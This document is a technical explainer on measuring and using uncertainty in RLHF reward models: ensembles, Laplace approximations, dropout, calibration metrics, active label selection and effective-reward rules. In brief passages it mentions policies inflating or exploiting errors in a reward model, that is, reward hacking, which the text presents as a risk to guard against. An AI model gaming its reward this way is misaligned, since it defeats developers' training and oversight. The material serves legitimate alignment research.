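A 50–50 vote has an entropy of 1 bit, and a vote certain to go one way has an entropy of 0. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that report uncertainty, sets out the standard decomposition of an ensemble's uncertainty. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction equals the average entropy of the members' predictions plus a remainder that measures how much the members disagree. The three ensembles below each have four members and an average prediction of 0.5.

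| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Members' disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 | 1 bit | 0.93 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The top row is what we hope to see for the pro-zoo and anti-zoo essays after thousands of votes, with every member predicting an even split. The bottom row might come from models trained on cooking questions and then used to compare two answers about tenancy law.

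The 0.71 bits are also the information expected from one more vote about which member is right. If the next judge picks A, the two members that predicted 0.95 become 19 times as plausible as the other two. In the top row, all four members assign the same probability to a vote for A, so that vote provides no information about which one to trust.

The average entropy still combines judgment noise with persistent disagreement, because an ensemble trained on anonymous votes can't separate them.

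### Training several models

Developers usually train the members of an ensemble on the same data, but with different random starting weights and a different order of examples. Sometimes they also give each member its own random sample of the data. To score a new response, they use the average of the members' scores as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty.

Training many full-sized reward models takes a lot of compute, so the members of most ensembles share one language model. In the version that needs the least compute, the shared model stays frozen and each member is a small network, or head, that converts the language model's output into a score. Scoring a new response then takes only one pass through the large model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, uses 100 heads, which add less than 5% to the size of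 a model with nine billion parameters. Each head includes a small network with fixed random weights and another that training adjusts. The adjustable network learns to cancel the random one on familiar text but has not been trained to do so on unfamiliar text, where the heads should therefore disagree.

Each ensemble member can instead have its own low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the language model's large weight matrices fixed and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has only 131,072 weights, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. With separate adapters, the members can differ in how they represent the text as well as in how they score it. This takes more compute because each adapter needs its own pass through the language model.

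Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so the members of any of these ensembles can differ by a constant while predicting the same preferences. If one member scores responses A and B at 1 and 0, and another scores them at 11 and 10, both predict that 73% of judges prefer A. Yet the standard deviation of A's score is 7.1, which suggests great uncertainty. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty on (r(A) + r(B))² during training, which keeps the scores centered near zero. Another solution is to measure the spread of the gap between A's and B's scores, since subtraction cancels the constants.

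### When the members are wrong together

Ensemble members can agree and still be wrong if their errors are correlated. Suppose each member's error in a score gap has a standard deviation of 1, and any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The standard deviation among the members will then be only about √(1 − 0.9), or 0.32, about a third of the standard deviation of each member's error. Adding members barely helps, because the average of 20 would still have an error with a standard deviation of 0.95.

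Sharing a pretrained language model is one source of such correlation. To measure it, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They trained five reward models per task from each version, again with different seeds. On data like the training set, the 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate. The largest averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

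The models differed much more on responses that one of them had selected. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, reward models from other pretraining runs scored that pick clearly lower than models from the same run did. This gap persisted in the larger models. Two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and chatbot replies. An ensemble built on a single pretrained model therefore misses errors that a second pretraining run would reveal.

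Separate pretraining runs are far too expensive for most developers, and they don't remove all the shared errors, because the ensemble members still learn from similar text and the same human labels. If judges tended to pick longer answers, every member may learn to favor length. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a case where all the members gave a positive score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the question. In such a case, the ensemble's uncertainty estimate would be low.

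### Uncertainty from a single model

Laplace methods use one trained reward model instead of several. They calculate how far its weights could change before the model fits the data noticeably worse. If the loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the data leave little uncertainty about that weight. The result is a normal distribution over the weights, centered on the trained values.

The simplest version covers only the last layer. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers z, and the score is the weighted sum θ · z. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. After training, the uncertainty of a response's score is

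u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p) · (z(A) − z(B))(z(A) − z(B))ᵀ.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, I is the identity matrix, and p is the model's predicted preference probability for each comparison.

Suppose z has only two entries, one for cooking advice and one for legal advice, and λ is 1. The training data contain 100 evenly matched comparisons in which the responses differ by 1 in the cooking entry and not at all in the legal one. H then has 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26 in the cooking position and 1 in the legal position. A cooking answer with z = (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1/√26, or 0.20. A legal answer with z = (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, the same as before training.

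Evenly split comparisons reduce this uncertainty the most, because the split affects H only through p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. Putting z(A) − z(B) in place of z in the formula for u gives the uncertainty of a score gap. After thousands of votes on the zoo essays, the uncertainty of the gap between them would rightly be very small. The uncertainty of each essay's own score could still be large, because comparing them gives no information about the value of what they have in common. Differences that don't show up in z have no effect on u. If a sound legal answer and a subtly wrong one have nearly the same z, they get nearly the same score and uncertainty.

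Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, apply a Laplace approximation to low-rank adapters instead, so that the uncertainty covers weights throughout the network. They first train a small reward model in the usual way, then compute the distribution over its adapter weights. For each new response, they calculate how sensitive the score is to each weight and combine these sensitivities with the distribution to estimate the score's uncertainty. According to *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025), the matrices take up a lot of memory even after simplification, and computing the sensitivities requires a backward pass at test time.

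Yang and colleagues also apply the method to each member of an ensemble. They treat the members' errors as independent, so the variance of the average score is the sum of the members' variances divided by n². For five members with a variance of 1 each, this is 0.2. The formula leaves out the differences between the members' scores, so the result is 0.2 whether the scores agree or differ widely. Adding the variance of the members' scores would account for this disagreement, which ensembles normally use to estimate uncertainty.

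Dropout is another way to get several scores from one model. It sets a random share of the network's internal numbers to zero, which developers often do during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout does the same at test time. Each random pattern gives a slightly different score, and the standard deviation of the scores serves as the uncertainty. For a weighted sum with dropout rate d and the usual rescaling, the variance is

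d/(1 − d) · Σ (θᵢzᵢ)².

The developer sets d, and this formula doesn't include the number of training comparisons. So more data narrow the spread only if they change the weights in the right way.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* tests four of these methods under the same conditions. It assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and that judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry rule. Under these assumptions, all randomness in the votes comes from the act of choosing, and uncertainty about a reward can come only from limited data. The model does not separately represent lasting differences between people.

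| Method | What is trained | Scores per response | Main cost at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a frozen language model | 20 | One pass through the language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters, each with a linear head | 8 | Eight passes |
| Dropout | A language model, with direct preference optimization | 20 | Extra passes through the last layer, plus the starting model |
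| Bayesian linear head | One linear layer on a frozen language model | 1, with a calculated u | One pass and a matrix product |

The Bayesian head omits the factor p(1 − p), because including it would mean recomputing H whenever the scores change. The uncertainty then depends on which responses the judges compared but not on how they voted.

Each method gives a score r and an uncertainty u, which form an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The researchers set β at 2 for the heads and dropout and at 0.5 for the Bayesian head. They call a prediction confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. This test doesn't account for errors that the two scores share. If three ensemble members score response A at 1, 2 and 3, and response B at 0, 1 and 2, each member predicts that 73% of judges prefer A. But with β = 2, the intervals run from 0 to 4 and from −1 to 3, so they overlap and the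 prediction counts as unconfident. Calculating the uncertainty of the difference between the two scores directly would avoid this.

The main measure is a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones:

C/(W + 0.2 · (1 − W)) − E/((1 − W) + 0.2 · W),

where W is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, C is the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and E is the share it ranks wrongly with confidence. Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly, and is confident about half of those and a fifth of the rest. Then C is 0.40, E is 0.04, and the ranking score is 0.37. Its uncertainty is useful, because 91% of its confident predictions are correct. But if the same model reported no uncertainty at all, every prediction would be confident and the ranking score would rise to 0.40. A high ranking score is therefore weak evidence that the uncertainty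 estimates are good.

Two calibration measures partly make up for this. One compares the predicted preference probabilities with how often the preferred response wins. The other checks whether the upper and lower bounds on those probabilities contain the observed frequencies. Very wide bounds always pass this check, so it is informative only alongside a measure that penalizes wide bounds. When choosing each method's settings, the researchers first required reasonable results on both measures, then picked the settings with the highest ranking score.

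They trained the models on three preference datasets with 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Models built on Skywork reward models, which were already trained on about 26 million comparisons, did better than those built on the general-purpose Qwen 3 language models.

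The advantage was largest for the two methods that keep the language model frozen, since they depend entirely on the numbers it produces. With a general-purpose starting model, the adapter ensemble and dropout did better, although the researchers tested these only on models with up to four billion parameters. Larger models gave diminishing returns because their confident correct predictions increased faster than their confident errors decreased. Calibration was similar across methods, except that the bounds from the ensemble of heads became much less reliable with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

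The practical advice for developers is to start with a good reward model and add a lightweight uncertainty method. However, part of Skywork's advantage comes from its higher accuracy, which the ranking score also rewards. The study didn't test whether better scores on these measures lead to better label selection or a better policy.

### An ensemble trained on ratings

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to measure variation in ratings and uncertainty from limited data together. The model learns from HelpSteer2's ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each attribute, then combines the attributes into one reward. An ensemble of three such models estimates the uncertainty from limited data as the largest difference between any two models' rewards.

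Lou and colleagues tried two training losses. One is the negative log-likelihood of the ratings under the predicted normal distributions. The other draws a random score from each distribution and penalizes its squared distance from the rating. Any spread increases that penalty on average, so this loss always pushes the standard deviations down. In practice they shrank to about 0.01. This version was still the most accurate on RewardBench, scoring 92.9, compared with 91.7 for the likelihood version and 92.0 for a model without standard deviations. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model's standard deviations are meaningful. Lou and colleagues used the likelihood version for their work on uncertainty.

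To test whether the ensemble recognizes unfamiliar material, the researchers compared its disagreement on examples from its training set with its disagreement on multiplication problems such as 233 × 6,124. The members disagreed far more about the multiplication. But the paper lists only three such problems, all with correct answers, so the disagreement can't have been a sign of errors. Bare arithmetic also differs from the training examples much more than anything a developer would need to detect in practice. In a more useful second test, on about 2,000 held-out prompts, the ensemble ranked responses more accurately when the researchers kept only those with low uncertainty.

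### Choosing which comparisons to label

A developer who can collect only a few thousand labels would like them to improve the model as much as possible. Choosing pairs on which the ensemble members disagree helps, as long as the disagreement reflects missing data. Choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% would waste many labels on pairs like the zoo essays, whose predictions would stay near 50% however many people voted.

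The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues. For each prompt, their language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. The system sends the judge the pair whose predicted preference probabilities have the largest variance across the 100 heads. When one prompt asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A vote on the lowest-variance pair would give the model almost no information. After each batch of 64 votes, the system updates both the reward model and the language model.

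With fewer than 20,000 labels, this system matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000. The uncertainty estimates explain only part of this tenfold reduction, because ordinary RLHF compared only responses from the original language model, while the new system kept comparing responses from the model as it improved. The paper also tested a version that updated continuously but chose pairs at random, and it did better than ordinary RLHF but worse than the full system.

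The labels came from a larger reward model that made choices by the Bradley-Terry rule, and the same model judged the results. The simulated judge's choices were therefore noisy but had no lasting disagreement or circular preferences, which matches the learning system's assumptions. The paper also projects that its method would do as well with a million labels as ordinary RLHF would with a billion, but this relies on extending the curve for ordinary RLHF from 200,000 labels to a billion.

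Uncertainty alone was a poor guide for choosing which answers to compare in another large test. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, used an ensemble of heads to choose two of the answers, and used a language model to judge them. They then trained a language model and a separate reward model on the resulting data. The table shows the improvement in percentage points over the starting model.

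| How the pair was chosen | Language model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain preference | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Highest and lowest random draws from the reward distributions | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair produced a worse language model than choosing at random. It produced a better reward model, but the difference was within the range that the researchers attributed to noise. The rules that worked selected pairs in which one answer was probably much better than the other. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better language models than 60,000 random ones. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the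 full original dataset.

Much of this gain seems to come from the difference in quality between the two answers rather than from the uncertainty estimates, since judging all 30 answers and taking the best and worst worked nearly as well. The ensemble finds such pairs with two judgments instead of 30. Choosing the answers with the highest and lowest average scores, without using the uncertainty, might do the same, but Melikidze and colleagues didn't test this.

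*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. The researchers trained language models of up to seven billion parameters with direct preference optimization on newly generated responses. Their rule picked prompts for which the model's responses were least predictable, then pairs with the largest predicted score gap. It took about 20 times as long per round as random selection and did not produce higher win rates. Its only clear benefit was keeping the weakest model from losing general abilities in some runs. However, the rule doesn't measure uncertainty from limited data. Responses to a poem prompt are hard to predict because many different poems would fit, even if the model can predict exactly which ones people like. The result is therefore more a warning about substitutes that need less computation than ensembles than about ensembles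 themselves.

These experiments all used AI judges. With human annotators, there is also the choice of whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that how informative a label is depends on the annotator as well as the pair, and describes methods that choose both together. Most selection rules assume a single set of preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) presents one designed for a single annotator, and suggests that such methods may have difficulty learning from the labels of a crowd with mixed preferences. If half the crowd likes long answers and half likes short ones, the next vote depends on who answers, and a system without annotator identifiers can't account for this when choosing the next pair.

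## Checking the uncertainty estimates

How to check a reward model's uncertainty estimate depends on what it estimates. A preference probability of 60% is a prediction about votes, so a developer can check it against votes. The spread of an ensemble's scores estimates how far off the model may be because it lacks data. A model can get one of these right and the other wrong, and measuring its accuracy is not enough to check either.

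### Scoring predicted vote shares

Let p be the predicted probability that a judge picks response A, and q the share of judges who do. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the averages of p and q in each:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) · |average p − average q|.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and each vote, counting a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0. For one pair, it is

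q · (1 − p)² + (1 − q) · p².

Log loss is the same formula that developers use to train on soft labels:

−q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p).

Lower values are better on all three measures. Suppose 90% of judges prefer A in half of the test pairs, and 60% prefer A in the other half. The three models below predict A in every pair, so each matches 75% of the votes.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
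|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on clear pairs, 60% on contested pairs | 75% | 0 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| 75% on every pair | 75% | 0 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| 95% on every pair | 75% | 0.20 | 0.228 | 0.787 |

ECE only compares averages, so the second model has a perfect ECE even though its predictions don't distinguish clear pairs from contested ones. The Brier score and log loss are lowest when p equals q on every pair, so they separate the first two models. Neither score reaches zero when people disagree. Even the first model, whose predictions are exactly right, has a Brier score of 0.165, which is the average of q(1 − q). A Brier score therefore means little unless we know how divided the judges were.

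Many datasets list the chosen response first, so *RewardUQ* counts each pair twice, once in each order, when it computes ECE. ECE also depends on the number of bins, and small test sets inflate it. With 500 single-vote comparisons spread evenly over ten bins from 0 to 100%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045 by chance.

### What a few votes can show

The true share q of people who prefer response A is unknown, and a handful of votes estimates it poorly. With n votes, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n). If q is 60% and five people vote, the standard deviation is 0.22, so two votes for A and four votes for A are both common results. The majority picks the less preferred response 32% of the time. With 101 votes, the standard deviation falls to 0.05 and the chance of a wrong majority to about 2%.

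Two models can still be compared fairly despite this noise. The Brier score and log loss are linear in q, so errors in the observed shares cancel out over many pairs, even with one vote each. They don't cancel out in the squared difference between p and the observed share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that even a perfect model has an average error of q(1 − q)/n on this measure, which is 0.048 in the five-vote example. This amount is the same for every model tested on the same votes, so it makes them all look worse without changing their order. Averaging s(1 − s)/(n − 1) over the pairs, where s is the observed share, gives an estimate of how much to subtract.

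Treating the majority's choice as the correct answer causes a worse problem. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) used about 1,500 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other, and earlier annotators had disagreed about all of the pairs. The paper scored an "oracle" that reports the vote shares themselves, so no model could do better. Against the majority's choice, the oracle's ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, an ordinary classifier. The oracle always names the majority's choice, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75%, and ECE counts the difference as an error.

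Baan and colleagues then applied temperature scaling, which divides all the model's log-odds by one number fitted on separate data. This cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. But the average distance between its predictions and the human vote shares, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1, fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. For comparison, they drew 20 of the 100 votes on each sentence pair and used the vote shares in that sample as the prediction. RoBERTa's predictions, both before and after temperature scaling, had far more large errors than the predictions from 20 votes.

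### How well calibrated Bradley-Terry models are

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an Anthropic paper, plotted how often people preferred the higher-scoring response as a function of the score gap. For models trained and tested on helpfulness comparisons, the results closely followed the logistic curve. Models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

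The Anthropic researchers limited this finding to responses like those in the training data. They also left out comparisons in which the judge expressed only the weakest preference. Including those pairs would probably have brought vote shares closer to even, and might have made the same predictions look overconfident.

The paper also found that calibration got worse at higher scores, and reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward those scores. On a separate set of human-written examples, the reward model was confidently wrong in three cases. In the worst case, a user asked how American presidential elections work, and the model strongly preferred a fluent answer with subtle errors to one that admitted ignorance. The human-written text was probably unlike the training responses, which all came from language models.

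More recent tests show that Bradley-Terry models can be too confident when people have no clear preference. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on pairs from MultiPref and measured the average probability each model assigned to the response it favored. They trained two of the models on MultiPref. The third, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, was not trained on it.

| Bradley-Terry model | Judges agree on a preference | Most judges call a tie |
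|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 79% | 66% |
| Trained on every vote | 67% | 58% |
| Skywork | 84% | 76% |

These averages can't fall below 50%, because they are for the response the model scores higher. Even so, 76% is too high for a tie. If three of four judges call a tie and the fourth picks a response, splitting the tie votes evenly gives that response only 62.5%. Training on every vote reduced confidence on ties, but also on pairs where every judge with a preference chose the same response. The models' score gaps were similar on pairs where judges had opposing preferences and pairs where they agreed.

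In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) examined the Bradley-Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where a model must find the one correct response among four. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities that each response was the best, then computed the expected calibration error (ECE). Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, though not always. The link was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence is a poorer guide in math because a small slip makes an answer completely wrong.

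That test concerns correct answers, not human vote shares. The formula in the appendix also divides each raw score r by the sum of the four scores, but Bradley-Terry scores can be negative and have no fixed zero. The probabilities make sense only if the researchers' code used e^r in place of r.

Evidence on unfamiliar prompts comes mostly from tasks with checkable answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) tested process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished math solution will end in the right answer. The models tended to overestimate this chance. Simple corrections such as temperature scaling often helped weaker models but typically failed on AIME competition problems, which differed from the 500 problems used for calibration. Fine-tuning the reward model to predict quantiles of the success rate worked better.

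Policies can also produce unfamiliar responses during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model for 100 steps with an AI judge's probabilities as the reward, and monitored the reward by checking all 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate the reward. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to collect new human votes on the policy's responses at several points during training. Doing this with several votes per pair would be the most direct test of whether Bradley-Terry probabilities remain accurate, but none of these studies did it.

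### Training AI judges to predict vote shares

Developers can train a model to predict the vote shares instead of correcting its probabilities afterwards. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with AI judges, which are language models that read two responses and write down the probability that the second is better. They compared two ways of using 50,000 labels.

In the first setup, each of 5,000 prompts had ten labels. The researchers fine-tuned the judge to write the share of labels that favored the second response. In the second, 50,000 prompts had one label each, and the judge learned by reinforcement learning. With y equal to 1 if the label favored the second response and 0 otherwise, the main version gave a reward of

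1 − (p − y)².

The judge's reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so its expected reward is highest when it predicts the true share of labels favoring the second response. If that share is 73%, predicting 0.73 gives an average reward of 0.80, while predicting 1 gives 0.73. The training data doesn't include the share, but the judge can learn it from votes on many similar prompts. One vote per pair is enough because the judge predicts only a probability. Learning the concentration of a Beta distribution would require more than one vote per pair.

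The test used 1,000 other prompts with ten labels each. The squared error below compares the predictions with the vote shares.

| Method | Gemma-2-9B: squared error | Gemma-2-9B: ECE | Qwen-2.5-7B: squared error | Qwen-2.5-7B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge's output probabilities | 0.116 | 0.129 | 0.178 | 0.210 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.083 | 0.117 | 0.153 |
| Fine-tuning on ten labels per prompt | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.114 | 0.134 |
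| Reinforcement learning on single labels | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.102 |

Reinforcement learning on single labels had the lowest squared error for both models. Li and colleagues attribute its lead over fine-tuning to the larger variety of prompts. A further experiment supports this explanation, since reinforcement learning did worse on the 5,000 prompts with ten labels each than on 50,000 single labels.

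For Gemma, temperature scaling, which fits just one number, achieved most of the reduction in squared error that reinforcement learning did, and a slightly lower ECE. That ECE is hard to interpret because the researchers computed it against the majority label, a practice that Baan and colleagues criticize. The squared error is the better guide. With ten labels per prompt, sampling noise accounts for at most 0.025 of it, so even the best judge's predictions were typically off by more than 20 percentage points.

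Training also made the judges less sensitive to the order of the responses. The untrained Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 90%. Order can't affect which response an ordinary reward model prefers, because it scores each one separately.

The study's main weakness is that its labels came from Gemini-2.5-Flash rather than from people. The model played randomly chosen characters, such as a safety advocate, a champion of concise writing and an everyday user, so the judges learned a pattern of disagreement that the researchers had designed.

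Two smaller tests used human votes. On PandaLM, where three experts judged each pair, the Gemma judge trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority 73.2% of the time, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. But their F1 scores, which give wins, losses and ties equal weight, were nearly equal, at 0.622 and 0.618. In the other test, human voters preferred one chatbot to another in 43.4% of comparisons, and the closest prediction was 36.6%. Neither test compares predicted probabilities with human vote shares for each pair.

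### Separate tests for separate claims

Li and colleagues note that their judges' estimates represent uncertainty about how people will vote, not uncertainty due to missing knowledge. Each use of an uncertainty estimate needs its own test, since a judge that predicts vote shares well may still fail to detect unfamiliar questions.

| What the estimate should show | Test data | Result to look for |
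|---|---|---|
| How far people disagree | New pairs with several votes each | Predicted shares close to vote shares |
| Where the model lacks data | Topics or policies missing from training | More errors where stated uncertainty is higher |
| Which cases to set aside | Pairs like those in actual use | Higher accuracy on the remaining cases |

To test whether the uncertainty estimates reflect a lack of data, a developer could leave all legal questions out of training and then collect votes on a few hundred pairs of legal answers. The estimated uncertainty should be higher on these pairs than on cooking questions, and highest on the legal pairs that the model gets wrong. Adding legal comparisons to the training data should lower it. Comparing an ensemble's members only with each other isn't enough, because they may all share a mistake that human votes can expose.

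To test whether an uncertainty estimate is useful, researchers discard the most uncertain cases and recompute accuracy on the rest. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on real conversations with users, applies this test by dropping pairs with small score gaps. Dropping the same number of pairs by score gap is also a good baseline for any more elaborate method, since every reward model already provides the gap. If dropping pairs by an ensemble's disagreement doesn't give higher accuracy than this baseline, the extra models aren't helping with this task.

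A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. A Bradley-Terry model trained on soft labels may predict the votes on cooking questions almost perfectly, yet give 90% to one of two legal answers that divide people evenly, with nothing in its output to show that the second estimate is less reliable. An ensemble trained on majority labels can have the opposite problem. Its members may disagree most on the topics where they make the most mistakes, but all predict 95% for a familiar pair that splits judges 60–40.

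Passing the usefulness test also doesn't show that a model's uncertainty estimates reflect gaps in what it has learned. The first model in the opening example predicts the exact vote share for every pair, 90% on clear pairs and 60% on contested ones. Discarding the contested half still raises its accuracy from 75% to 90%, because individual votes on those pairs are hard to predict. The test doesn't show that the probabilities are right either. Multiplying every score gap by five turns a prediction of 60% into 88% but doesn't change how the pairs rank by confidence, so the accuracy after discarding is the same.

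After recalibration, a model may be well calibrated only on data similar to the data used to recalibrate it. *WildReward* reports an ECE of 2.76% after fitting two parameters that convert score gaps into probabilities. The researchers fitted them on half of a benchmark and tested them on the other half, so the result doesn't show whether they would work for prompts outside that benchmark.

### Testing the width of a distribution

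A distribution can have the wrong width even when its mean is correct. ECE, the Brier score and log loss don't measure this error because they use only the mean. For example, Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have a mean of 0.5, so they get identical results on all three.

Several votes per pair make it possible to test the width. Suppose a model outputs the same Beta distribution for many pairs, and the distribution describes what the model knows about each pair's true vote share. If the mean is m, the concentration is c and each pair has n votes, the observed shares should have a variance of

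(m(1 − m)/n) · (c + n)/(c + 1).

For the two distributions above, this gives the following standard deviations.

| Votes per pair | Beta(1,1) | Beta(50,50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.07 |

With five votes per pair, a few hundred pairs are enough to tell the two apart. If the observed shares have a standard deviation of 0.34 and the model outputs Beta(50,50), the model's distribution is far too narrow, even though its average prediction is right. Hong and colleagues' calibration test could not have detected this error.

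Models that predict ratings need a similar check. Suppose a model gives a range for each response that should contain 80% of people's ratings. If half the responses are uncontroversial and half are divisive, the ranges could contain every rating of the uncontroversial responses but only 60% of the ratings of the divisive ones, and the overall figure would still be 80%. To find the error, a developer has to check the narrow and wide ranges separately, and check whether people's ratings vary more where the model predicts they will.

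A Beta distribution may instead describe how personal preferences vary within a population. To test its width, the developer then has to ask some people about the same comparison more than once. With only one vote from each person, the developer can estimate only the overall share of votes for each response.

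## Using uncertainty when training and selecting responses

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both need one score per response. A developer whose reward model outputs a distribution, or whose ensemble outputs several scores, has to reduce that output to a single number. The rule for doing so determines how the uncertainty affects training or response selection.

Suppose five reward models score two answers to a legal question. Answer A gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and answer B gets 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

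| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 2.4 | A |
| Lowest score | −1 | 2 | B |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1 | 1.9 | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 | 2.3 | B |

When a reward model predicts a full distribution of scores, a low quantile can replace the lowest score. Using the 0.01 quantile made Siththaranjan and colleagues' models less likely to prefer harmful responses.

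Choosing the highest-scoring of many responses tends to pick one whose score is too high, which is the argument for scoring cautiously. If one of the five models overrates a bad response by 10 points, the mean rises by 2 points, but the lowest score usually doesn't change. However, using the lowest score also rejects good responses that a single model underrates.

### Two derivations of an effective reward

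*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives rules of this kind from two starting points. In both, the policy learns by reinforcement learning with a drift penalty of strength β, and each response has a distribution of possible rewards r. The aim is to find the effective reward, the single number that should replace that distribution.

The Bayesian derivation imagines that each response either succeeds or fails, and that a response with reward r succeeds with probability e^(r/β). (The rewards are shifted so that the highest possible one is 0, which keeps the probability at or below 1.) If r is uncertain, the chance of success is the average, E[e^(r/β)]. Bayes' rule, with the starting model π₀ as the prior, then gives each successful response y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · E[e^(r/β)]. The usual solution for a known reward is π₀(y)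 · e^(r/β), so the two match if

effective reward = β · log E[e^(r/β)].

The effective reward is never below the mean, so the Bayesian rule raises uncertain rewards. Suppose β is 1 and a response's reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2. The mean is 1, but the effective reward is 1.43.

The robust derivation imagines an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution p with a worse one, Q, but pays β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

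minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)].

The adversary's best choice multiplies the probability of each reward by e^(−r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, this raises the probability of a zero reward from 50% to 88% and lowers the average reward to 0.24. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.33 gives an effective reward of 0.57. The robust rule lowers uncertain rewards or leaves them unchanged.

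The Bayesian rule is optimistic because it treats e^(r/β) as a chance of success. Uncertainty alone doesn't require optimism. A developer who wants the highest expected reward, minus the drift penalty, should use each response's mean reward, because the expected reward depends only on those means. The developer therefore needs a separate reason to be cautious, such as the risk that the policy will exploit errors in the reward model.

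If the rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the Bayesian rule gives μ + s²/(2β) and the robust rule gives μ − s²/(2β). In this case, the robust rule is the same as the older rule of subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean, with the multiple set to 1/(2β). With an ensemble, the robust rule also approaches two other older rules, taking the mean score as β grows and taking the lowest score as β shrinks toward zero.

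Here β sets both the penalty for drift and the penalty on the adversary. Hahami and colleagues tie the two together for simplicity and note that they could differ. With β at 0.1, the normal formula subtracts five times the variance. Answer A, whose scores have a variance of 4, would get 3 − 20 = −17, although no model scored it below −1. The exact formula gives −0.84. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the normal formula as the default for small ensembles, which provide too little data to estimate the finer shape of the distribution. Even the variance, estimated from five scores, has a typical error of about 71%. When β is small, the exact formula seems safer, since it can't fall below the lowest score. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains better policies.

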